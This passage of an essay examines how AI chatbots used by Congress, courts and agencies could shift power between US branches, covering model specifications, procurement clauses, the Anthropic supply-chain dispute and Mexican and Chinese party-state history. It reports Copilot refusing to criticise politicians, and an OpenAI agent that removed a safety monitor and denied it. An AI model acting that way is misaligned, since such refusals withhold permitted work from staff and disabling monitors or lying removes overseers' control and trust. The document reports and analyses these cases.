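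OpenAI trusts competition to discipline vendors, reasoning that those that restrict users too much will lose customers. Competition works less well in Congress, where aides use products that the chamber chooses. Many aides have a second chatbot, though, which offers some protection if it runs on a different company's model.

### Copilot's refusal

House staff have run into one of these layers in Copilot, which won't criticise parties or politicians. A staffer showed the Washington Post an exchange in which Copilot replied that it couldn't create content that "criticizes or condemns" them, including tweets attacking Democrats or Republicans. The reply appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story.

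The restriction probably doesn't come from OpenAI's Model Spec, although the government version of Copilot runs on OpenAI's models. The 2025 version of the Model Spec allows models to write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, as long as the speech isn't aimed at a particular group. It also says that models should never avoid a topic only because it is controversial, and argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

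So someone probably added the restriction later, possibly Microsoft or the House. Either could have had a sensible reason. OpenAI's usage policies, which are separate from the Model Spec, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and House ethics rules forbid staff to campaign with official resources. But an aide who reads the refusal can't tell who added the restriction, so they don't know whom to ask for an exception.

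A refusal is a fairly weak kind of agenda power because it is visible. The aide knows what Copilot left out and can write the tweet herself. If Copilot had quietly toned down her criticism instead, she would have had less reason to look elsewhere.

Refusals could matter more in committee work. If Copilot refuses to draft a report that accuses a cabinet secretary of misleading Congress, an aide with a deadline may try milder wordings until one works, and the report may end up saying that the committee "has questions" about the secretary's testimony. The Post's example concerned only tweets, so Copilot might help with the report. But the House has about 3,000 Copilot licences in use, so one setting could lead many offices to use the same mild wording.

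### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

The House has approved both ChatGPT and Claude, so its staff use models built to two different specifications. Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's specification as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as concerned with character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's October revision may have increased the contrast.

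The developers take similar positions on political neutrality. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people across political divides. It wants Claude by default to use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, without pretending the evidence is balanced when it isn't. Vendors can change some of these defaults.

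OpenAI also wants its models to be objective by default. Under the 2025 version of its rulebook, a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal would generally set out the laws and the competing views without taking a stance. It would take a stance on fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery. Under the 2026 revision, a model can take a side if the user asks but should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

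The two companies differ more over the law. OpenAI instructs its models to operate within the law where they are used. If local law forces a model to leave something out, the model should tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect the rule of law. But it says Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them, because laws may fail to anticipate what AI makes possible or may change in ways that make abuses of power easier.

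OpenAI's red lines on concentrated power rule out persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these unchanged. They mainly cover what a government or company might do to citizens, so a president could take over Congress's control of spending without crossing any of them.

Anthropic's constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such efforts, as a soldier or an employee might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold those in power to account, and whether they are acting openly.

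Suppose a White House lawyer asks for a draft order that would pay for a border wall with money Congress set aside for roads, and lawyers disagree about whether this is legal. Claude and OpenAI's models would probably both help, because the order would be public and a court could review it. If the lawyer also wanted the order kept secret and written so that no court could hear a challenge, Anthropic's text gives Claude a clear reason to refuse, while OpenAI's text gives its models a reason to refuse mainly if the plan is unlawful.

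This makes Claude look like the better guardian of the separation of powers, but it would also put Anthropic in an awkward position. If Claude refused to help the White House and then helped the House's lawyers attack the order, a private company's idea of legitimacy would have affected a dispute between two elected branches. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document, so an officeholder using one can't assume that all of it applies.

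### How closely models follow the documents

OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. It had said the same of the version a year earlier. Constantin reports that the week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. GPT-5.5 also gave the Washington Post mostly left-leaning answers, which fall short of OpenAI's default of objectivity.

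*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) reports encouraging results from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved a model's results on the test but not on separate audits.

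Seven months later Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These accounts are compatible. Training generalised poorly in Kutasov and colleagues' last experiment, and their better methods show that this is avoidable. But Lindsey was describing Anthropic's efforts more broadly and wrote after the company had those results, so his statement is probably the better guide to how Claude behaves across the many tasks officeholders give it.

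Neither account is about politics. If the training works only in narrow contexts, Claude might refuse to help with an obvious coup, which resembles the examples in its training. It might still draft a dull clause in a spending bill that shifts power from Congress to the president, and most encroachments look more like that than like a coup.

A developer with poor control over its model also has less agenda power to abuse, because if it can't reliably make the model neutral, it can't reliably use it to push legislators towards the policies it prefers. But the model will still leave things out and favour some framings, and officeholders will find it harder to predict which ones from the specification. OpenAI is now asking its models to use more discretion, and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that they need good judgment in situations their instructions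 don't address.

### Who should write the rules?

Some critics object to companies writing these documents at all. Gilad Abiri argues in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that an AI constitution written by a private company lacks legitimacy because it doesn't come from the political community that has to live with it. He wants the public to help write one.

A comparison with federal agencies supports this objection. Before issuing a binding regulation, an agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and respond to the important ones. People affected by the regulation can challenge it in court. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with its new Model Spec, but it doesn't have to respond, and nobody can appeal. If officeholders in three branches rely on its models, its rules could affect more government decisions than many regulations do.

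OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a way to spread control. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape, and opposes leaving control to a few. The 2025 Model Spec also says that the goal of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", which is why OpenAI lets users and vendors change many of the defaults.

The better argument for publishing specifications is that unpublished rules are worse. Every developer has to reward some answers over others in training, so a company that publishes no rules still has them. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, welcomed the spec's first version in 2024 because people could debate it, ask for changes and check the models' behaviour against it.

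He then did some of this himself. In 2024 he objected to a rule headed "comply with applicable laws", which barred the model from promoting or facilitating illegal activity, because American law doesn't generally require that. By October 2025 the rule required only that the model operate within legal constraints, although a separate rule still barred it from helping with illicit behaviour. In 2026 he noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level, where nobody could override it, to the user level. OpenAI may not have changed anything because of him, but he had to be able to see the rules to object to them.

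Advisers such as legal textbook writers and think tank staff have never needed a democratic mandate, and officeholders are free to ignore them. A legislator can usually tell which think tank wrote a report and find another that disagrees with it. With an AI product, however, she may not know whose rules produced the answer, and a rival product may run on the same model.

Publication is an improvement, but it covers only the developer's role. Anyone can read OpenAI's position on refusing political topics, yet Copilot refuses them anyway. An aide who wants to know why would learn more from Copilot's system prompt and filter settings. The 2025 executive order on AI neutrality doesn't govern what Congress buys, so the House would have to ask Microsoft for the prompt and settings itself.

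## Can one branch gain control over the AI systems the others use?

The House can press Microsoft about Copilot because it chose the product and could choose another. In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *AGI and the division of powers within government*, the economist Tyler Cowen considered what would happen if someone else controlled that choice. He imagined an AI system that could evaluate regulations better than human analysts and write better Supreme Court opinions. If everyone could use it, few problems would arise. But if it were very expensive, or the law restricted it for national security reasons, someone in government would have to decide who got access.

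Cowen assumed that the president could call the system a weapon of sorts and use it at will. He wondered whether the president could also veto other people's access, or whether any member of the House or the Federal Reserve's staff could ask it questions.

Access to AI is a smaller problem than Cowen feared, because almost anyone can now use a leading model. But a branch that can shape or withdraw an AI system the other branches rely on has a way to influence how they reason, and the American executive has several ways to try to gain that control.

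### Terms for what agencies buy

The mildest way for one branch to gain control over the AI systems the others use is to set conditions on what the government buys. The July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" sets two. Models must put accuracy first and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. They also must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

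The order does not bind Congress or the courts. It covers executive and military departments, independent establishments within the executive branch, and wholly owned government corporations. It doesn't cover the Government Accountability Office either, which audits the executive for Congress, because the order cites only the first half of a legal definition and that office is named in the second half.

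Vought's memorandum directs agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about the system prompt, output filters and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise. Merve Hickok criticises it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If Hickok is right, the memorandum gives the White House limited control even over the models its own agencies use.

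### The dispute over Claude

The administration went much further against Anthropic, which had opposed the use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. They also ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. Judge Rita Lin recounts these steps in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the record the government offered to justify them "slim".

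Anthropic sued 17 agencies, from the Pentagon to the National Endowment for the Humanities, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not given the company proper notice or a chance to respond. MeriTalk reports that she also ruled against orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon may still switch to another supplier if it does so lawfully.

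According to Law & Crime, Lin rejected one claim, that the officials had exceeded their legal authority and violated the separation of powers. So Anthropic won on its own rights to free speech and fair treatment. Those rights wouldn't help Congress or a court that wanted to keep using a model after its developer had agreed to change it.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different law. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. It held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to Civil Rights Litigation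 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not the sort of risk the law describes. Lin's ruling was still in effect that day, so the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic remained in force but the government-wide ban did not.

The president addressed the ban to federal agencies, and the House still allows its staff to use Claude. The Senate's March 2026 list of approved chatbots leaves Claude out. The ban was then only days or weeks old, but the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the Senate, which could have had other reasons, such as price, security reviews or lack of demand.

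The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have affected the courts indirectly. Suppose a company sells legal research software that runs on Claude to both judges and the Pentagon. To keep its Pentagon contracts, the company would have had to stop doing business with Anthropic. Judges would then have got a different model's reading of the law, even though nobody had ordered the courts to switch. Some federal judges already use Claude through CoCounsel, a legal research tool.

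### Three versions of a contract clause

On March 6, 2026, soon after the ban, the General Services Administration published a draft clause for federal AI contracts, 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have let the government use a vendor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. In effect, every vendor would have had to accept the terms that Anthropic had resisted.

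After vendors objected, the June draft narrowed the licence to the purposes of each contract and the product's commercially available features, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. The agency also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the draft kept the neutrality rule, and Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting to the draft in August, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

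The agency issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, which changes its buying rules before any formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 and will remain policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The agency planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

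| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except those built into common products such as word processors | Purchases of language models that handle government data, including AI-enabled document tools |
| Neutrality | No favouring "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | The same rule without the example | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; no ban on partisan judgments |
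| When officials can suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |

The final clause requires less political neutrality than the drafts did, but it gives officials more discretion. Officials can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" or any other factor they choose, and can suspend it without finding a fault. Hamilton's warning that a power over someone's support is a power over their will also applies to vendors. A vendor that can lose its federal customers at any time has a reason to guess what officials want and provide it.

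This clause may affect the other branches more directly than the executive order does. The March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through the General Services Administration, and the agency's deals for ChatGPT and Claude are open to Congress and the courts. Contracting officers can also add the final clause to existing contracts. A court that buys ChatGPT through such a deal could therefore get it on terms that an executive agency wrote. The court could avoid those terms by negotiating its own contract, but it would probably not get the half-price discount.

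Control over the records also matters, because a judge's prompts would reveal much about how she was approaching a case. The March draft would have given "the Government" ownership of all prompts and answers without separating one branch's from another's. It offered some protection by requiring vendors to log any human access to the data and to get written consent from the body that placed the order before moving it elsewhere.

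### How federal terms could change everybody's model

Contract terms that bind only agencies can also change the model a senator uses, if the developer finds it cheaper to change the model for everyone. A developer facing a new federal requirement can build a separate government version, change its general model or give up the contract, and a purely commercial developer will choose whichever costs least.

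Suppose the contract is worth $50 million a year. If the developer can meet the requirement by rewriting a system prompt, a government version might cost $1 million, while changing the product for everyone might lose $10 million in sales to other customers. The developer will make the government version, and the product Congress uses will stay the same. But if the requirement affects training, a separate model might cost $200 million. Changing the general model is now the cheapest option, at $10 million, and every officeholder who uses it will get the change.

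The March rule against refusals explicitly didn't require retraining, so vendors could probably have limited its effects to the systems agencies use. The June rule on neutrality covered the choice of training data and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) as well as system prompts, so it was more likely to affect other customers' systems too. Some developers might welcome this, because those customers also want accurate and balanced answers.

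The same arithmetic explains why the supply chain designation was such a strong threat. If changing the general model would cost $80 million in lost customers, the developer in the example would rather lose the $50 million contract. But if refusing also costs it $500 million in business with defence contractors, it will change the model. Anthropic had offered Claude to all three branches for $1, so direct revenue from that deal can't have been much of an incentive. Anthropic sued instead of giving in, which suggests that principle, reputation or confidence in the courts can outweigh such a calculation.

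### Withdrawing a model and seeing it early

Export controls can affect all of a developer's customers at once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the withdrawal and argues that the administration now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

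This comes closest to Cowen's scenario. A House office that relied on either model would have lost it for 19 days, and so would a company that supplied one to judges, even though neither had a contract with the Commerce Department. The practical harm was probably small, because they could have switched to an older Claude model or a competitor's. But the power could matter a great deal in a dispute between branches. If a president had a model withdrawn while a committee was using it to review a million pages of his administration's records, the committee might miss its deadline.

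The administration can also see some models before everyone else. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials could use that time to look for dangerous abilities, which is a good reason for early access. But they could also test how a new model interprets a disputed statute and word a regulation accordingly, before any judge's clerk or congressional aide had used the model.

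A month's early access to a new model gives the executive little advantage if the old and new models give similar answers. It would give the executive more influence if officials could ask for changes as a condition of a smooth release, because those changes would reach every branch. Outsiders can't easily check whether officials do this. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

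### Who should set the terms?

The government's case is that somebody has to decide how these models behave, and if elected officials don't set terms for the tools that agencies use, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will, and voters can't remove their executives. Buyers normally specify what they want, and the executive order presents its rules as a way to meet the government's duty as a buyer to avoid inaccurate models, citing an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. The case is especially strong for the armed forces, which can't easily change suppliers in the middle of an operation.

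Critics answer that someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and the executive has given itself that role. The order gives only one example of an ideological dogma, and the president's opponents are more likely to hold it. Lin found that the government acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. If other developers expect the same treatment, they may soften their models' answers about the administration, including answers to people who work for Congress.

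I find the argument from elections convincing for the AI systems agencies use, but not for anyone else's. Members of Congress are elected too, and part of their job is to examine what the president does, so it would be odd for the president to choose the AI systems they use to do it. Judges aren't elected, but the reasons for keeping them independent of the executive apply at least as strongly to the AI systems that help them interpret the law.

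### What Congress and the courts can do in return

The simplest defence is for each branch to buy its own AI systems. The House has kept Claude on its approved list while the president tries to remove it from agencies. Each chamber and the courts could also write their own contract terms, including a right to the disclosures that Vought's memorandum lets agencies request. But buying separately doesn't help if the developer changes the general model or has to withdraw it.

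Congress could write Henderson's reading into the supply chain statute that the appeals court interpreted, and it could also narrow the Commerce Department's powers over AI models. But the president can veto such a bill, and if everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to prevent an override. Congress therefore usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop something the executive can do alone.

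Congress has more bargaining power over funding than over ordinary legislation, because an agency's annual funding runs out unless Congress renews it. For example, Congress could forbid the Commerce Department to spend any of next year's money on withdrawing AI models without a court's approval. The president can veto that bill, but then the department goes without its funding. The drawback is that a lapse in funding stops useful work as well as the work Congress objects to.

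Courts can block an unlawful order at least temporarily, as Lin did within a month of the ban, but only after someone with a legal right to sue brings a case. The executive order on "woke AI" expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and a developer that quietly adjusts its model to please officials has no reason to sue. Congress could still summon the developer's staff and ask them under oath what the administration had requested, if a majority in at least one chamber supported doing so.

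## What do single-party control and party-states show about branches that are separate only in form?

A congressional majority's willingness to question the administration usually depends on whether it belongs to the president's party. Parties therefore provide some evidence from long before AI about what happens when formally separate bodies take direction from one source. The mild case is unified government, in which one party controls the executive and every chamber of the legislature. The extreme case is a party-state, in which a single ruling party directs all the organs of the state.

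### Separation of parties

In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), Levinson and another legal scholar, Richard Pildes, argue that apparent rivalry between the American branches is mostly rivalry between parties. When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, members of Congress have a partisan reason to resist the president. When one party holds both, they think it is a fantasy to expect Congress's institutional self-interest to make members resist the president, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. A single party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

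Levinson and Pildes are no more hopeful about the courts, concluding that strongly independent judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary". Judges generally uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised it or at least silently accepted it, so a loyal Congress also weakens judicial review. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's September 2001 authorisation of military force was enough to justify military detentions. The Bush administration then relied on the same authorisation to defend its surveillance programme.

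Similarly, in veto player theory, if American parties were disciplined, a party that held the House, the Senate and the presidency would count as one veto player under the absorption rule, and a party that held two of the three would leave two veto players. Tsebelis thinks American parties are too loose for this, so he always counts three veto players and lets the distance between them vary. In 1993 and 1994, when Democrats held all three institutions, the players were close together but not identical, and President Clinton's healthcare plan still failed.

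An older case is harder for Levinson and Pildes to explain. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his laws. Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate, and the Senate killed the plan by 70 votes to 20. Sunstein told NYU Law that the article's thesis may be overstated in places, and pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president. (Sunstein added that Specter had not had much success, so the example helps Levinson and Pildes about as much as it hurts them.)

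Courts don't always give way either. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* agrees with Levinson and Pildes but concedes a partial exception for judges who resisted parts of President Trump's first-term agenda. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic is a later exception, since Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress at the time. The appeals court that sided with the Pentagon was applying an act of Congress, and Levinson and Pildes would expect judges to defer in roughly that situation.

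Gregory Elinson objects that "unified" and "divided" government are incomplete guides, because disagreement within a party also matters. Even a Congress controlled by the president's opponents has yet to mount a sustained defence of its own powers. *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) gives the example of House Democrats, whose disagreements delayed an impeachment inquiry into Trump for many months and limited the charges. A president's opponents must agree with each other before they can do much to stop him. Shared AI advice might even help them agree, if they are divided over a question of fact.

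### Laws and investigations

Mayhew found that Congress does not pass far more major laws under unified government, although it should if unified government turned three veto players into one. Tsebelis attributes this finding to the filibuster.

The president's party had roughly enough senators to end a filibuster on its own in only six years between 1946 and 2006, and those years offer a rough test of this explanation. The four years from 1963 to 1966 were among the most productive in the history of Congress, which created Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. In the other two, 1977 and 1978, President Carter achieved little despite his party's large majorities. A party with enough votes can therefore pass a great deal, but only if its members agree on what to pass.

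The filibuster lets forty-one senators stop a bill, but it doesn't let them open an investigation or issue a subpoena against the majority's wishes. Under unified government, laws therefore remain fairly hard to change, but a president can more easily take powers from Congress without a new law. This is why Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party subpoena power and similar tools.

The evidence on investigations is mixed. Mayhew also counted the most publicised congressional investigations of the executive and found them about as common under unified government as under divided government. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz used a broader measure in 2008 and found that Congress investigates more when control is divided. Their result fits Levinson and Pildes's argument better, and their study covers more recent years, when the parties were further apart.

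Divided control also has drawbacks. Patricia Kirkland found that it makes late budgets more likely in American states, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* (2019). There may be reasons to regret that shared advice makes veto players agree, but their disagreements can delay a school's funding.

### Mexico under the PRI

Mexico's constitution of 1917 provides for a president with a veto, a two-chamber congress and a Supreme Court. Yet the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Weldon (1997), in *Political Sources of Presidencialismo in Mexico*, wrote that no other president in Latin America appeared to have such wide-ranging powers, and that the Mexican president dominated both the legislature and the judiciary.

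The president's control over careers explains much of this. From 1933 the constitution barred legislators from serving consecutive terms, so every member of the lower house needed a new job within three years. The president was the party's undisputed leader, and its nomination practically guaranteed a seat. In the early 1960s the opposition held six of the 178 seats in the lower house. *Los gobiernos sin mayoría en México* (Casar 2007) attributes party discipline mainly to the president's power over members' political futures.

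*Judicial Independence* (Domingo 2000) describes Mexico's Supreme Court as passive in politics and subservient to the executive. Constitutional amendments after 1917 had weakened the Court's independence, and the regime also co-opted its judges. The ruling party still found the Court useful because it supported the regime's claim, at least in speeches, to govern under the rule of law. A branch can keep its building, budget and ceremonies because it doesn't interfere with the executive.

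In July 1997 the PRI won only 239 of the 500 seats in the lower house, and in 2000 it lost the presidency to Vicente Fox of the National Action Party. Almost none of the formal rules about bills and vetoes had changed. The table compares the two periods, using Casar's figures.

| | While the PRI had a majority | After July 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| President's bills approved by the lower house | 97% | 84% (1997–2000), 78% (2000–03), 53% (2003–06) |
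| Presidential vetoes | None from 1970 | None until 2000, then 16 by 2006 |
| Constitutional disputes between president and Congress | None (1994–97) | 14 (1997–2006) |
| Bills passed per three-year legislature, from all sources | About 157 | About 321 |

Mexican presidents vetoed 255 bills between 1917 and 1952, 18 between 1952 and 1970, and none in the next thirty years. The constitution still gave them the power, but a president who controls the majority rarely receives a bill worth vetoing. Judging the health of Mexico's separation of powers by how seldom the branches clashed would therefore have meant rating the worst years highest. Similarly, a fall in vetoes after the branches began to share AI advice would not by itself show that the separation of powers was healthy.

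By Casar's count, Mexico's Congress passed twice as many bills after 1997 as before, and the most common voting pattern was for all the parties to vote the same way. In nine years the lower house formally rejected only four of the presidents' bills and left most of the others it disliked pending. These figures don't support the many Mexicans who expected paralysis after 1997 or later believed it had happened. New laws also created a federal audit office and a right of access to government information, checks that a dominant president has little reason to want.

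The totals don't show some important failures, however. Tax and energy reform, central to both presidents' plans, didn't pass. Casar also points out that the figures leave out bills a president never sent because he expected to lose. In 2004 the opposition rewrote Fox's budget so thoroughly that his own party voted against it. He vetoed it, the first budget veto since the 1920s, and the quarrel became a constitutional dispute.

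Parties were more disciplined when they held the presidency. When the PRI held it, at least one of the party's deputies broke ranks in 26% of votes. After the party lost it, the figure rose to 68% and then 77%. The figure fell for Fox's party once he took office. The average share of rebels was still small in both parties, but the pattern suggests that PRI deputies had been obedient partly because of what a president could do for them.

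### When the Mexican court began to rule against the party

Mexico's Supreme Court also changed, though the reason is less clear. It decided 63 constitutional cases that only it could hear between 1917 and 1994, and nearly 2,000 in the following fifteen years. A 1994 reform had replaced the justices and let the Court strike down laws for everyone, so some of the increase would probably have happened even if the PRI had kept its majority.

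Julio Ríos-Figueroa's *Fragmentation of Power and the Emergence of an Effective Judiciary in Mexico* tries to separate the two causes by looking at the Court's rulings from 1994 to 2002, after the reform had begun. The Court became more likely to vote against the PRI when the party lost the lower house in 1997, and more likely still when it lost the presidency. He argues that judges can risk angering politicians who are too divided to retaliate. A party that controls both the presidency and Congress can ignore a ruling, amend the law or punish the court, but when rivals share power, one of them will often benefit from the ruling and protect the judges.

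In *When and Why "Law" and "Reality" Coincide?*, Pozas-Loyo and Ríos-Figueroa apply similar reasoning to Argentina and Chile. They argue that judges can be more or less independent than formal guarantees imply, depending on how power is distributed among the ruling groups.

A shared AI adviser could also unite Congress and the president against a court, and buying separate software for the judges wouldn't help much with that.

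Mexico has since moved back towards one dominant party. In 2024 the governing party, Morena, and its allies amended the constitution to make all judges, including those on the Supreme Court, stand for election. Nexos' *The Judicial Storm* (2025) includes an essay by Guadalupe Salmorán-Villar on the risk of capture, in which a party or another organised interest controls who becomes a judge.

### China's party and its state

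China's legislature, ministries and courts are formally distinct organisations with different legal duties, but the Communist Party holds them together, mainly through appointments and committees. China doesn't claim to separate powers in the American sense. Its constitution makes the National People's Congress the highest organ of state, and in 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court publicly rejected the separation of powers and judicial independence as mistaken Western ideas.

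The party's Organization Department manages the careers of senior officials. The Congress formally elects or approves the premier, the ministers and the head of the Supreme People's Court, but the party chooses the candidates beforehand and normally offers one for each post. Inside each ministry and court, a party group of senior members, usually led by the minister or the court's president, makes the important decisions. The premier and the chair of the Congress both sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small top leadership group, so when the Congress reviews the government's work, a member of that committee presides over the review of a colleague's record.

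Sometimes two bodies are separate only in name. China's National Supervisory Commission, which investigates corrupt officials, is a state organ legally accountable to the National People's Congress, but it shares its offices and staff with the Communist Party's discipline commission.

China's constitution says that courts exercise their power independently, without interference from administrative bodies, social organisations or individuals, but it doesn't include the Communist Party in that list. A party committee for political and legal affairs supervises the police, prosecutors and courts together. In many places the local police chief used to chair this committee, so a judge who doubted the police's evidence was working under the police chief's supervision. The party concentrates on sensitive cases, and judges decide most contract disputes and divorces without instructions from it.

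China's full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill, although its members sometimes show displeasure. In 1992, when it approved the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze, about a third of the deputies voted no, abstained or didn't vote. Its smaller Standing Committee, which does most of the legislating, defeated a bill in April 1999, when a proposal to replace road charges with a fuel tax received 77 of the 78 votes it needed. The committee passed it six months later.

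Most of the real resistance comes from ministries and provinces. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy projects, including the long dispute over the dam, and found constant bargaining. A ministry and a province have the same official rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. An upstream province that would lose farmland to a reservoir could hold up a plan that the water ministry and a downstream province wanted. Susan Shirk described the general practice in *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993). If the agencies agreed on a policy, their superiors usually ratified it. If they didn't, the matter went up to the leaders or stayed unresolved.

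In effect, the leaders let these agencies veto decisions, and could withdraw that power. Bargaining was strongest over budgets and construction, and much weaker over security or senior appointments. Xi Jinping has since moved many decisions to party commissions that he chairs. Agencies also bargain for their own interests, which may have little to do with the public's. But these interests persisted under one ruling party, which shows that common direction doesn't make organisations identical when they have different jobs and budgets. Sharing an AI system is unlikely to make the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy want the same things, since even a party that could dismiss their Chinese counterparts didn't achieve that.

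### Where the comparison with a party breaks down

Unlike an AI system, a ruling party can punish people. A Mexican deputy who defied the president might never hold office again, while a senator who ignores ChatGPT's advice loses nothing. A party also has a goal, usually to stay in power, and coordinates its members to achieve it. The evidence from party-states therefore greatly overstates how much a shared adviser could affect officeholders' ambitions by itself. That evidence would be a closer guide if one party or branch gained control of the adviser, since it could then combine its own power over officeholders with the adviser's influence.

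A party and an adviser also cause different kinds of mistakes. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong criticising the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the countryside that was already causing hunger. After Mao dismissed him, many officials who knew that the harvest figures were false were afraid to say so, and the famine killed tens of millions of people.

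Officials who rely on the same AI adviser might speak freely and still report no error, because they all sincerely believe the same wrong figure. This is less cruel than the silence Mao imposed, but it may take longer to end. When the PRI lost its majority, Mexico already had politicians who disagreed with its policies and were waiting for the chance to vote against them. Officials who share a mistaken belief have no reason to correct it until someone brings them new evidence.

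A party is also visible to voters, because its name is on the ballot and its opponents have good reason to publicise its failures. Few voters know which AI models their representatives' aides use, and sometimes the aides don't know either. AI systems such as Copilot have no opposition party to publicise their failures.

Alternation in office, which made a large difference in Mexico, therefore does less when the parties share an adviser. Suppose two disciplined American parties take turns controlling the presidency and both chambers. On the pesticide scale, the stricter party would want a law of 6 if the official estimate of the harm were right, and the other party would want 4. The pesticide is in fact slightly less harmful than the estimate, so each party would be best served by subtracting 1, which gives laws of 5 and 3. But both parties' aides consult the same AI system, which leads them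 to add 2 instead.

The stricter party passes a law of 8. Voters find it too strict and elect the other party, which passes a law of 6. The election has moved the law by two points, the full difference between the parties' values. But the law is still three points stricter than the new majority would want if it had the facts, just as the old law was three points too strict for the old majority.

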